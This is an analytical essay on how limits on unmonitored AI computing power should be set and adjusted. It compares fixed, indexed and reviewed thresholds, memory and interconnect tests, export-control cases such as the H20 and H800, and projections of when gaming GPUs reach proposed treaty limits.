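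The table assumes that the best gaming card improves by 28% a year, the average rate from the RTX 3090 in 2020 to the RTX 5090 in 2025. For data-center chips and the world's stock of AI computing, it uses growth rates from a forecast that Kumar and Manning draw on. In that forecast, chips improve 1.65-fold a year, and the stock grows 2.25-fold a year because companies also install more chips. The training times are based on MIRI's assumptions that training uses 8-bit arithmetic and runs at half of peak speed.

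| The limit follows | Growth per year | Limit after 3 years (H100-equivalents) | Limit after 5 years (H100-equivalents) | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP at the 5-year limit | Top gaming cards allowed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed) | none | 16 | 16 | 2 years | about 11 |
| Best consumer device | 1.28-fold | 34 | 55 | 7 months | about 38 |
| Best data-center chip | 1.65-fold | 72 | 196 | 2 months | about 130 |
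| World AI computing power | 2.25-fold | 182 | 923 | 13 days | about 630 |

A household with one or two gaming cards would still be well within even the fixed limit after five years. The argument from consent is therefore weaker against an aggregate limit of 16 than against a per-chip limit, or against MIRI's requirement to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. A fixed aggregate limit would first affect small studios, university labs and gaming cafés.

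### Following the best consumer device

The most direct way to keep consumer machines outside is to set the limit at a multiple of the best one:

limit = 37.8 × computing power of the best consumer device

With the RTX 5090, the limit is 37.8 × 0.42, or 16 H100-equivalents. A per-chip limit can also be tied to the best gaming card. If it were set at twice that card's TPP, it would have been 4,560 when the RTX 3090 was the best card, close to the US line of 4,800. With the RTX 5090 it would be 13,408, still below the H100's 15,824.

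Of the three automatic rules, this one raises the limit most slowly, but it does so in jumps that depend on release dates. Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, reports a leaker's claim that NVIDIA is prioritizing its data-center business over gaming. If the rumor is right, the limit would stay at 16 for about three years. A new card with the average gain of the last two generations would then raise it to 27 at once, and the time needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP would fall from two years to 14 months.

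NVIDIA would also be setting the limit on its own products, and could raise it for everybody by selling a few hundred very expensive cards under a gaming label. A TPP-based limit would rise by half if a gaming card gained 50% at 4 bits and nothing at 8, as Blackwell Ultra did, even though the card would add little to anyone's ability to train at 8 or 16 bits.

The *SCALE Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, has a safeguard against the first trick. Representative John Moolenaar wrote it to cover exports to China and several other countries, not gaming cards, but it shows how an indexing rule can be put into legal language. Each year the Commerce Department would set a ceiling on the performance of exported chips, at no more than 110% of the performance of the best chip made in China. If that chip had a TPP of 12,000, the ceiling could be at most 13,200.

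A Chinese chip would count only if factories produced enough of it to meet at least 25% of the restricted buyers' estimated yearly demand. Prototypes and demonstration batches would not count, and if no chip qualified, the department would refuse all the exports. A consumer index could likewise include only devices that make up at least, say, 5% of a year's graphics card sales.

The bill would also bar the department from setting the ceiling below the previous year's unless it told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required a cut. That gives exporters stability, but it would be dangerous in a safety limit because it would lock in any increase that a manufacturer had engineered. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's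 introduction in April.

### Following data-center chips or the world total

A limit can also follow the AI industry:

limit = 4.2 × computing power of the best data-center chip

Blackwell Ultra is 3.8 H100-equivalents, so this again gives 16. Baker and colleagues use a loose version of this approach when they define a large project by "thousands of high-end AI chips". They chose the phrase to keep pace with the industry, because today's industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. A thousand high-end chips were 1,000 H100-equivalents in 2022 and are 3,800 with Blackwell Ultra.

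Data-center chips have been improving faster than gaming cards, so this rule soon allows much more than households need. After five years, someone could own about 130 top gaming cards without telling anybody. The rule also gives the manufacturer a bad incentive, since every faster chip makes it legal to own a larger cluster without monitoring. Heim and Koessler's example of an automatic rule for training has a similar flaw. It sets the threshold at the scale of the largest run or at a tenth of it, so a company that trains a model ten times larger than any before raises the threshold tenfold for its competitors.

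The third automatic rule gives a fixed share of the world's AI computing power:

limit = share × world AI computing power

If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, a limit set at 0.8 per million of that total would be 16 H100-equivalents. This version best suits inspectors, because their margin of error grows with the total. But it requires a census of the world's chips, and any error in the census would cause a proportional error in the limit.

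US export policy already sets some limits as shares. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify, with evidence, that they have kept shipments to China under half the American total (Mayer Brown, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that this would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, sales will likely be even higher over time, and no law stops officials from extending the policy to newer chips.

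Moolenaar's proposals would add a second limit alongside the per-chip ceiling, capping total AI computing power at a share of America's. His 2025 letter, summarized in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), would cap China at 10%. The bill would cap all the restricted countries together at 5%. If the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents, the bill's cap would be 500,000. If the American total grew 2.25-fold in a year, the cap would rise to 1.1 million without a change to the rule.

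Raising the limit as hardware improves makes sense for a country competing with another, because what matters is the rival's relative position. It makes much less sense if the limit is meant to prevent dangerous training. At the five-year limit in the table, a training run that MIRI's treaty forbids outright would take 13 days, and anyone could do it without supervision.

### Scheduled review

The EU's AI Act sets a fixed threshold that the European Commission can amend. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes letting an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe.

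Review is the only one of the four methods that can respond to evidence about danger, and it can move the limit down. Its weakness is what happens between reviews. If training methods improve threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the effective limit just before a review is:

effective limit = limit × 3^(years between reviews)

If reviews are two years apart, by the second review 16 H100-equivalents can do work that needed 144 at the first. With one year between reviews the figure is 48, and with two months it is about 19. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing a threshold at least every couple of months, which seems about right at this rate of progress, though few international bodies work that fast.

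Reviews also depend on an institution continuing to carry them out. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, but President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. An automatic rule keeps adjusting the limit even if nobody reviews it. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override such a rule. The most defensible combination is probably a consumer hardware index with a volume test, plus a reviewer who can lower the resulting limit.

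### Whether danger rises with the market

The main objection to all the automatic rules is that a model doesn't become safer because graphics cards got faster. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware lets more people afford a given amount of computing, but the amount needed for a given ability stays the same. Regulators who raise a limit to reduce the burden therefore accept a higher risk. Arms control has mostly used fixed limits. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a figure that wasn't based on how large a bomb anyone could build.

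The comparison is imperfect because kilotons measure the explosion itself, while H100-equivalents measure computing power, whose results depend on the method used. But it shows that governments can agree on a numerical limit and keep it unchanged.

Defenders of a rising limit reply that an unenforceable limit protects nobody. Aarne and Petrie think that recalling the gaming cards people already own would probably be impractical, and that a ban on selling new ones would therefore barely hinder a malicious buyer. If small amounts of computing did prove dangerous, police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with the threat either way, and the restrictions would only burden everyone else.

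The reply seems right that inspectors can't find a 16-chip cluster by looking for it, but it goes too far. Old cards break and new ones are faster, so stopping sales would hold down the total amount of unmonitored computing power even without a recall. A limit that inspectors can't check also still constrains most companies and universities, and whistleblowers can report violations.

The reply also leaves open whether the higher limit is safe. If 16 H100-equivalents were enough to build something catastrophic, a limit of 55 would be unsafe even if it could be enforced. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that AI won't always take enormous computing power to build, which is why MIRI proposes a research ban.

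A consumer index would raise the limit 3.4-fold over five years. If training methods improved threefold a year, each chip would become 243 times as effective for training over the same period, whether or not the limit changed. The risk from small clusters therefore depends far more on how fast training methods improve than on whether the limit is fixed or follows gaming cards.

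## The case for measuring more than computing speed

Fixed and rising limits both count operations per second, and other researchers and legislators think the problem is relying on that one number. Between 2020 and 2025, the TPP of NVIDIA's top gaming card nearly tripled, but its memory grew by only a third and its fastest link to other cards barely improved. A limit that also covered memory and links might still distinguish a gaming card from a data-center chip years after the two had reached the same speed.

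A speed limit can also miss data-center chips that perform well in practice despite low rated speeds. The best-known example is the H20, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to stay under US export limits.

### The H20

The H20 performs 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8, for a TPP of 2,368. That is 15% of the H100's TPP and about a third of the RTX 5090 gaming card's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, which has the same arithmetic hardware as the H100 but more memory. Yet the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, citing chip analysts at SemiAnalysis.

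The reason is memory bandwidth. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight from memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the most that one user can get is:

- H100: 3,350 gigabytes per second / 70 = 48 tokens per second.
- H20: 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens per second.

Each weight needs one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per token, so 57 tokens take about 8 trillion operations. That is under 3% of what the H20 can do in a second, and the H100's extra speed would go unused.

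This calculation somewhat overstates the H20's advantage, because companies serve many users at once, and one pass through the weights can then produce a token for each of them. On paper, the H20's computing speed would become the bottleneck at about 37 users, and beyond that the H100 would pull ahead. The 20% advantage therefore holds only for some workloads.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The Institute for Progress described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but that comparison is by number of chips. By TPP, the order came to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of Colossus. If the H20's 20% advantage held for everything the buyers ran, the order would have been worth about 1.6 million H100s for inference, or about eight times Colossus.

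The Institute for Progress argues that limits meant to restrict training should also cover inference, because inference has become part of making models. Developers use existing models to write training data, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempted answers and learns from the ones that score well. The institute proposed either adding memory bandwidth to the export limits or restricting every data-center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory.

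| Property | RTX 5090 (gaming) | H20 (data center) | H100 (data center) | H100 relative to RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,704 | 2,368 | 15,824 | 2.4 times |
| Memory capacity | 32 GB | 96 GB | 80 GB | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 1.9 times |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 7 times |
| Performance density | 8.9 | 2.9 | 19.4 | 2.2 times |

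The gaming card beats the H20 on speed and density, and loses badly on memory and links.

### Memory capacity

The H100 has 2.5 times as much memory as gaming cards, and the original Blackwell chip has six times as much. These gaps are about as wide as the gaps in speed, but they should close much more slowly. If gaming cards kept to their average growth from 2020 to 2025, they would match the H100's TPP about three and a half years after the RTX 5090's release, but would take about 14 years to match the H100's memory.

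That forecast assumes that manufacturers want to keep gaming cards short of memory, but they could add more at little cost. NVIDIA already sells the RTX 5090's chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100 has, as a workstation card called the RTX PRO 6000. Buyers can add memory too. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites news reports of Chinese workshops that fit consumer cards with larger memory chips.

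Unified memory is a bigger problem for a capacity test. Some small desktops and laptops already have 128 gigabytes of it, so they have more memory than the H100 while doing a small fraction of its arithmetic.

### Memory bandwidth

Bandwidth is the best single guide to how fast a chip can run a model for one user, so a bandwidth limit would have covered the H20. But bandwidth does not separate data center chips from gaming cards well. The H100 has less than twice the bandwidth of the RTX 5090, a smaller gap than for TPP. At recent growth rates, gaming cards would close the bandwidth gap in about four years.

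Two RTX 5090s also have more combined memory bandwidth than one H100. If each card holds half of a model, both can read their halves at the same time.

Manufacturers can adjust memory bandwidth as easily as they adjust speed. NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2, a version of the card for China, has a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA lowered the bandwidth by disabling four of the card's 16 memory channels, which also cut its memory to 24 gigabytes, and kept the price and advertised AI speed of the version it replaced. The new bandwidth is 4% below the threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second that recent bills in Congress also use.

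Restricting high-bandwidth memory itself would be harder to get around, because a chip either has it in the package or doesn't. Few factories can make it, and Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. No current gaming card uses it, but AMD's Radeon VII did in 2019. Such a rule would have covered that card but not an ordinary workstation with far more memory.

### Links between chips

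The gap between consumer and data-center hardware is widest in interconnect speed, which determines how well chips can share one large model. The H100's links are seven times as fast as the RTX 5090's, and a Blackwell chip's are 14 times as fast. The gap has been growing because NVIDIA's later gaming cards lack the dedicated link that the RTX 3090 had.

Good networking can make up for weak chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, describe a Huawei system that joins 384 Ascend chips with optical cables and competes with NVIDIA's best server rack. They attribute its engineering advantage to the system's networking and software as well as its chips. A limit on chip speed would not account for that advantage.

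The first US limit, in 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast enough and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which had the H100's computing speed but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. Officials concluded that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET reports, and dropped the link test in 2023. DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, according to the Institute for Progress.

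Experience with the H800 suggests that the gap in link speed matters less for training than its size implies, at least when engineers work hard to get around it. Links are still useful for deciding which chips to count together, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* makes a broader objection to judging chips one at a time. Where buyers can network chips in similar ways, what matters is performance per dollar. Older H100-type chips achieve about 70% of Blackwell's performance per dollar for training, a much smaller difference than their datasheets suggest. The objection applies to every property in the table and is a strong reason to apply any memory or speed test to clusters as well as single chips.

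### Performance density

Density reflects how modern a chip is, but manufacturers use modern factories for gaming cards too. The RTX 3090 had a density of about 3.6, while the RTX 4090, made with a newer process, reached 8.7. Chip size makes little difference to density. The RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with less than a quarter of the RTX 5090's TPP, has a density of about 8.4. A density test alone would therefore cover cheap cards, so it works only alongside a minimum speed.

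The H20 shows how a designer can slip between the two. Under the 2023 US rules, data-center chips below the main thresholds still fall under lighter controls if they have either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. NVIDIA kept it below both by giving a large, modern die very little computing power, which lowers density without weakening the chip's memory or links.

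### What the chip is sold for

US rules also depend on whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers. CSET explains that officials look for features such as a high-bandwidth socket and read the manufacturer's press releases and datasheets. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, face only the lighter controls, and only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

Of the candidates, a limit based on a chip's market label spares consumers most directly, however hardware changes. But the manufacturer chooses the label, which doesn't measure what the chip can do. IAPS estimates that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and give three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money, so buyers who can't get data-center GPUs have good reason to try them. NVIDIA's software license forbids using its consumer cards in data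 centers, but that is unlikely to deter a buyer who is building a secret cluster.

IAPS still advises keeping the label for now because it knows of no technical definition that GPU designers couldn't get around. It wants officials to replace the label once someone finds such a definition. It also notes that manufacturers have their own reasons to keep consumer cards weak at large AI jobs, since otherwise companies would buy them instead of data-center chips. That incentive could reverse if consumer cards became the only product manufacturers could legally sell to Chinese AI companies.

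This seems sound for an export rule, since officials can watch sales and revise the rule if gaming cards start turning up in Chinese data centers. It is less suited to a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not use such a label.

### Combining the tests

A rule that combines several properties must specify whether a chip has to exceed all the thresholds or only one. The 2022 export rule restricted only chips that had both high computing speed and fast links between chips. This approach exempts consumer hardware for a long time, since gaming cards have slow links, but it also lets designers avoid the rule by staying below either threshold. The H800, which was designed this way, appeared within months.

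The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill on chip exports to China and other rivals, takes the opposite approach. It repeats the thresholds of an earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), and a chip needs to reach only one of them:

- a TPP of 4,800;
- either of the two combinations of TPP and density that the H20 narrowly missed;
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two added together.

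The H20 is below every speed and density threshold, and its link bandwidth, about 1,030 gigabytes per second including PCIe, is just under the 1,100 threshold. The bill covers it because of its memory bandwidth, 4,000 gigabytes per second. The threshold for the sum of memory and link bandwidth stops designers from avoiding the bill by keeping each one slightly below its own threshold.

But the RTX 5090 also exceeds the thresholds for TPP and memory bandwidth, so the bill has to exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers. The extra measurements extend the limit to more data-center chips, but gamers' access to powerful chips still depends on this old distinction. The bill had come close to passage by December 2026, when *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense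 bill.

It needs a second exemption, for central processors, the main chips in ordinary computers. According to CSET, designers now build matrix arithmetic into these chips, partly because GPUs are scarce and moving data between chips is slow. As a result, export limits written for GPUs have begun to cover some central processors. Each new threshold creates more cases like this, and somebody has to settle them and keep the numbers current. Under the Senate bill, the Commerce Department could change a threshold only with an interagency committee's approval, and not until two years after sending Congress a required AI strategy.

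### The memory test in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have also moved beyond speed alone. The web version of the treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers a cluster only if its computing capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Their current draft covers a cluster if either its computing capacity or its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which for memory is 1,280 gigabytes. They say the memory cap is meant to prevent illicit training spread over several clusters, but they still regard operations per second as the most important measure for training.

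The test changes little for some chips and a great deal for others:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Most chips allowed by speed | Most chips allowed by memory | Most chips allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (gaming) | 24 GB | 111 | 53 | 53 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 32 GB | 37 | 40 | 37 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 4 | 4 | 4 |

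The earlier wording would have let someone keep 106 H20s without telling anyone. The memory test closes most of that serious gap, and it also rules out a second eight-chip H200 server. It would make no difference to owners of the newest gaming cards, because those cards have nearly as much memory for their speed as an H100.

The drawback of a memory test is that it restricts machines with a lot of memory but little speed. The draft doesn't define accelerator memory, so it is unclear whether unified memory counts. If it does, a design studio with 11 of NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktops, which have 128 gigabytes each, would be over the limit with about 1.4 H100-equivalents of computing power. Under the speed test alone, the studio could have more than a hundred of these desktops. If unified memory doesn't count, a manufacturer could avoid the memory test by building a fast AI chip around a shared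 pool of memory.

The technical body could count only memory that the processor reads faster than, say, 1,000 gigabytes per second. The DGX Spark reads its memory at 273 and would be exempt, while memory on the H20 and the RTX 5090 would still count. But Apple's 2025 Mac Studio already reaches 819, so desktop computers might pass the threshold within a generation or two, and the body would then have to decide whether to change it.

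## When gaming cards, workstations and laptops reach the limits

Some consumer hardware is already past one of the limits. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, released in October 2022, has a TPP of 5,285, above the current main US per-chip threshold of 4,800. NVIDIA's DGX Station, a deskside workstation, has nearly four times the computing power of an H100, so governments would monitor its sale under MIRI's draft treaty, which covers sales above one H100-equivalent. Owners of gaming cards are much further from the draft's limits on what one person may keep, which are 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Owners of some small desktops could pass the memory limit with three machines, depending on how officials define memory.

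### What current machines add up to

The table shows how many of each machine an owner would need to exceed each limit. It lists launch prices because retail prices have changed from month to month in 2026.

| Machine | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Launch price | Units to exceed 16 H100-equivalents | Units to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming card, 2022) | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 GB | $1,599 | 48 | 54 |
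| RTX 5090 (gaming card, 2025) | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 GB | $1,999 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop (2025) | about 3,650 | 0.23 | 24 GB | laptops from $2,899 | 70 | 54 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (professional card, 2025) | about 8,000 | 0.51 | 96 GB | about $8,500 | 32 | 14 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark (small desktop, 2025) | 2,000 | 0.13 | 128 GB unified | $3,999 | 127 | 11 |
| Desktop with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (2025) | about 950 | 0.06 | 128 GB unified | about $2,000 | about 270 | 11 |
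| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra (2025) | about 900 | 0.06 | 512 GB unified | $9,499 | about 280 | 3 |
| NVIDIA DGX Station (desk-side workstation) | 60,000 | 3.8 | 252 GB, plus 496 GB of slower memory | no list price | 5 | 6 (2 if the slower memory counts) |

NVIDIA has stopped making the RTX 4090, so buyers now find it mostly secondhand. For the DGX Spark and the AMD and Apple machines, the last column applies only if unified memory counts.

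For NVIDIA's recent gaming cards, TPP is 64 times the 32-bit speed of their ordinary arithmetic units, measured in trillions of FLOP/s. NVIDIA lists that speed as 35.6 trillion FLOP/s for the RTX 3090, 82.6 trillion for the RTX 4090 and 104.8 trillion for the RTX 5090, and multiplying by 64 gives the right TPP for all three, apart from rounding. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, a third-party database, puts the fastest laptop version at 57 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 3,648 by the same calculation.

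The RTX PRO 6000 is faster than the RTX 5090, although both use the same chip design. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, NVIDIA enables 188 of the chip's 192 processing blocks in the professional card and only 170 in the gaming card. A higher clock speed accounts for the rest of the professional card's lead.

The AMD and Apple figures are estimates based on the number of arithmetic units and their clock speeds. They exclude the separate AI processor in each chip. AMD rates its AI processor at 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would add 400 to the machine's TPP but still leave it below a tenth of an H100's.

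Two of the rows show how differently the two limits work. For the RTX 5090, speed matters first, because the 38th card passes 16 H100-equivalents and only the 41st passes 1,280 gigabytes. For the Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, only memory matters:

- 1,280 / 512 = 2.5, so the third machine is over the limit.
- Three machines have a combined TPP of about 2,700, or 0.17 H100-equivalents.

Those three Macs together have about 40% of the computing power of one RTX 5090. It is hard to see why a safety rule would forbid them but permit 37 gaming cards, which have nearly 100 times as much.

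Ordinary laptops show the problem with counting unified memory even more clearly. In most of them the graphics processor shares the main memory, so an office with 41 laptops of 32 gigabytes each would hold 1,312 gigabytes in one building. Unless officials exclude most unified memory, the memory limit would cover a large share of the world's offices from the day it takes effect.

### What 16 H100-equivalents cost in gaming cards

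The price quoted for 16 H100s in 2025 was about $500,000, or $31,250 each. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gave the launch price of the RTX 5090 gaming card as $1,999 and its release date as January 30, 2025. At that price, the 38 cards needed to match the peak speed of 16 H100s cost about $76,000.

| Card | Price per card | Cards to exceed 16 H100-equivalents | Total | Share of $500,000 |
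|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 at launch, 2020 | $1,499 | 112 | $168,000 | 34% |
| RTX 4090 at launch, 2022 | $1,599 | 48 | $77,000 | 15% |
| RTX 5090 at launch, January 2025 | $1,999 | 38 | $76,000 | 15% |
| RTX 5090, September 2026 | $5,090 | 38 | $193,000 | 39% |
| RTX 5090, November 2026 | $6,599 | 38 | $251,000 | 50% |

The September price comes from TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). The November price, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, is the lowest among 21 models on sale at the American retailer Newegg.

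The number of cards needed fell by a fifth between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, but the cost at launch hardly changed because the price rose as much as the speed. Since then the cost has more than tripled. At the November price, a dollar spent on an RTX 5090 bought about a third less peak AI speed than one spent on an RTX 3090 in 2020, before allowing for inflation. If the worry is how much computing power a hobbyist can afford, the situation had improved by late 2026, even though the RTX 5090 was three times as fast as the RTX 3090.

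The comparison with H100s is rough. The $500,000 is a 2025 figure, and the shortages that raised gaming card prices may have raised it too. Neither total includes the computers that hold the chips, which would add a good deal to the gaming card total because most desktop computers hold one card. At full load, the 38 cards alone draw 21,850 watts, which would need 13 ordinary American household circuits.

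Exceeding 16 H100-equivalents takes 127 DGX Sparks, which would have cost $508,000 at launch, slightly more than the H100s. Exceeding the memory limit takes only 11, which would have cost $44,000.

### How fast gaming cards improve

The TPP of NVIDIA's top gaming card rose 2.94-fold from the RTX 3090 in September 2020 to the RTX 5090 in January 2025, equivalent to one doubling every 2.8 years.

The average combines two generations with very different gains. Tom's Hardware put the RTX 4090's gain over the RTX 3090 at 132%, and the RTX 5090's gain over the RTX 4090 at only 27%. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, doubling would take 6.7 years.

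The specifications explain the slowdown. For the RTX 4090, NVIDIA moved from a Samsung 8-nanometer process to a newer one at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and TPP per watt rose from 6.5 to 11.7. The RTX 5090 used the same TSMC process, and TPP per watt stayed at 11.7. Its whole gain came from a chip about 23% larger and a power limit that rose from 450 to 575 watts. A company can't repeat these increases many times in a card that has to plug into a home computer.

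Cheaper cards have improved more slowly than the flagship:

| NVIDIA product line | TPP, 30 series (2020) | TPP, 40 series | TPP, 50 series (2025) | Gain in the last generation | Doubling time, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, 4090, 5090 | 2,277 | 5,285 | 6,704 | 27% | 2.8 years |
| RTX 3080, 4080, 5080 | 1,905 | 3,119 | 3,602 | 15% | 4.8 years |
| RTX 3070, 4070, 5070 | 1,300 | 1,866 | 1,976 | 6% | 7.2 years |

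The flagship is the first card to cross any limit, but few gamers own one, which matters for the argument about consent. If each product line kept improving at its own pace, a card in the RTX 5080's class would match an H100 in about 2035, and one in the RTX 5070's class would do so in the late 2040s.

Two or three cards are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI fitted one to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. For the top GPUs, which it defined as those with the best performance per dollar in each month, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.69 years (95% confidence interval 2.40 to 3.30). The doubling time was 2.31 years for all the GPUs and 2.00 years for the 26 that researchers commonly used for machine learning. Epoch suspected that this last trend was faster partly because laboratories spent more on better chips over time.

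TPP has been a fixed multiple of 32-bit speed in the last three flagships, so Epoch's rate applies to them directly. Its data end in 2021, so the rate reflects neither the big jump of 2022 nor the small one of 2025. Still, it is close to the 2.8-year figure from the flagships, which is some reason to treat the 6.7-year pace as a slow case rather than the new normal.

### Projected dates

With a doubling time, the date when a card reaches some target follows from one formula:

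years = doubling time × log2(target / current)

To equal one H100, a card must reach 15,824, which is 2.36 times the current figure of 6,704, or 1.24 doublings. At 2.8 years per doubling, that takes 3.5 years from January 2025, or until mid-2028. Four cards in one computer reach 16 H100-equivalents when each equals four H100s, which takes 3.24 doublings. A single card reaches 16 after 5.24 doublings.

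The dates below are plain arithmetic on those rates. Neither NVIDIA nor Epoch AI has forecast them.

| Event | Flagship pace, 2020–2025 (2.8 years) | Epoch AI's trend (2.69 years) | Flagship pace, 2022–2025 (6.7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card equals one H100 | mid-2028 | mid-2028 | 2033 |
| Four cards in one PC reach 16 H100-equivalents | early 2034 | late 2033 | 2046 |
| One card reaches 16 H100-equivalents | late 2039 | early 2039 | 2060 |

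By the same formula, halving the limit brings every date forward by one doubling time. If MIRI's treaty body cut the limit from 16 to eight, four cards in one PC would reach it in 2031 at the 2.8-year doubling time. Raising the limit from 16 to 64, which some readers of the draft prefer, would push the date back by 5.6 years, to about 2039, and raising it to 160 would push it back by more than nine years.

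Computers with four top gaming cards are rare. Four RTX 5090s draw 2,300 watts, more than a 15-amp American household circuit can supply, and NVIDIA asks for three free expansion slots per card, while an ordinary case has only seven or eight. Some enthusiasts build such machines, using open frames or water cooling and a higher-amperage circuit. Most gaming computers would reach 16 H100-equivalents only when a single card does.

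### Whether a single card can get that far

The 2039 date for a single card assumes that chips keep improving at the old rate for 14 more years, which Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives reason to doubt. The paper fits a model to 1,948 GPUs and finds that smaller transistors and more processing cores explain nearly all of the progress since 2006. Transistors can't shrink much below the size of an atom, and each core needs some minimum number of transistors. The model's median dates for reaching these two limits are 2030 and 2033, after which speed levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s at 32 bits, not counting the Tensor Cores.

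The RTX 5090 does 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second, which is already at the bottom of that range. Multiplying the top of the range by 64 gives a TPP of 64,000, or about four H100-equivalents. If the model is right and gaming cards keep their present balance of ordinary units and Tensor Cores, four cards in one PC would reach 16 H100-equivalents only in the most favorable case, and one card never would.

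NVIDIA could give more of a gaming card's silicon to matrix arithmetic, as it does in the H100. The H100 has a 32-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 236 per trillion. A gaming card with that ratio at the top of Epoch's range would have a TPP of 236,000, which is 15 H100-equivalents.

Most of the model's gaps point the other way. Epoch left out 3D designs, which stack layers of circuits, and assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at their past rate until progress stopped. Manufacturers can also put two large chips in one package, as NVIDIA does with Blackwell in data centers, though that raises the price and power use. At the RTX 5090's efficiency, a card with 16 H100-equivalents would draw about 21,700 watts. The third row of the table is therefore best read as "not before the late 2030s, and possibly never".

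The date for matching one H100 depends much less on physics. The H100 uses the same generation of TSMC process as the RTX 5090 but gets 22.6 units of TPP per watt, about twice as many. A gaming card with that efficiency would need 700 watts to match it, which is high but not absurd. NVIDIA could probably have sold such a card in 2025 if it had been willing to let it compete with its data-center chips.

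A change in number format could also bring the date forward with little change in the hardware. If the next flagship gaming card improved by the average of the last two generations and also got a 50% boost in 4-bit performance only, as Blackwell Ultra did, it would have 1.09 H100-equivalents on paper.

### The slowdown of 2026

As of 2026, the next generation of gaming cards seems likely to be late, which could delay when gaming cards reach the limits. AI companies are buying so much memory that little is left for other products. TechSpot's *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive* (2026) reports that two well-known leakers now expect NVIDIA's next gaming cards in 2028. If the cards come in the second half of that year, the gap since the RTX 5090 will be 41 to 47 months, compared with an average of about 26 between earlier generations.

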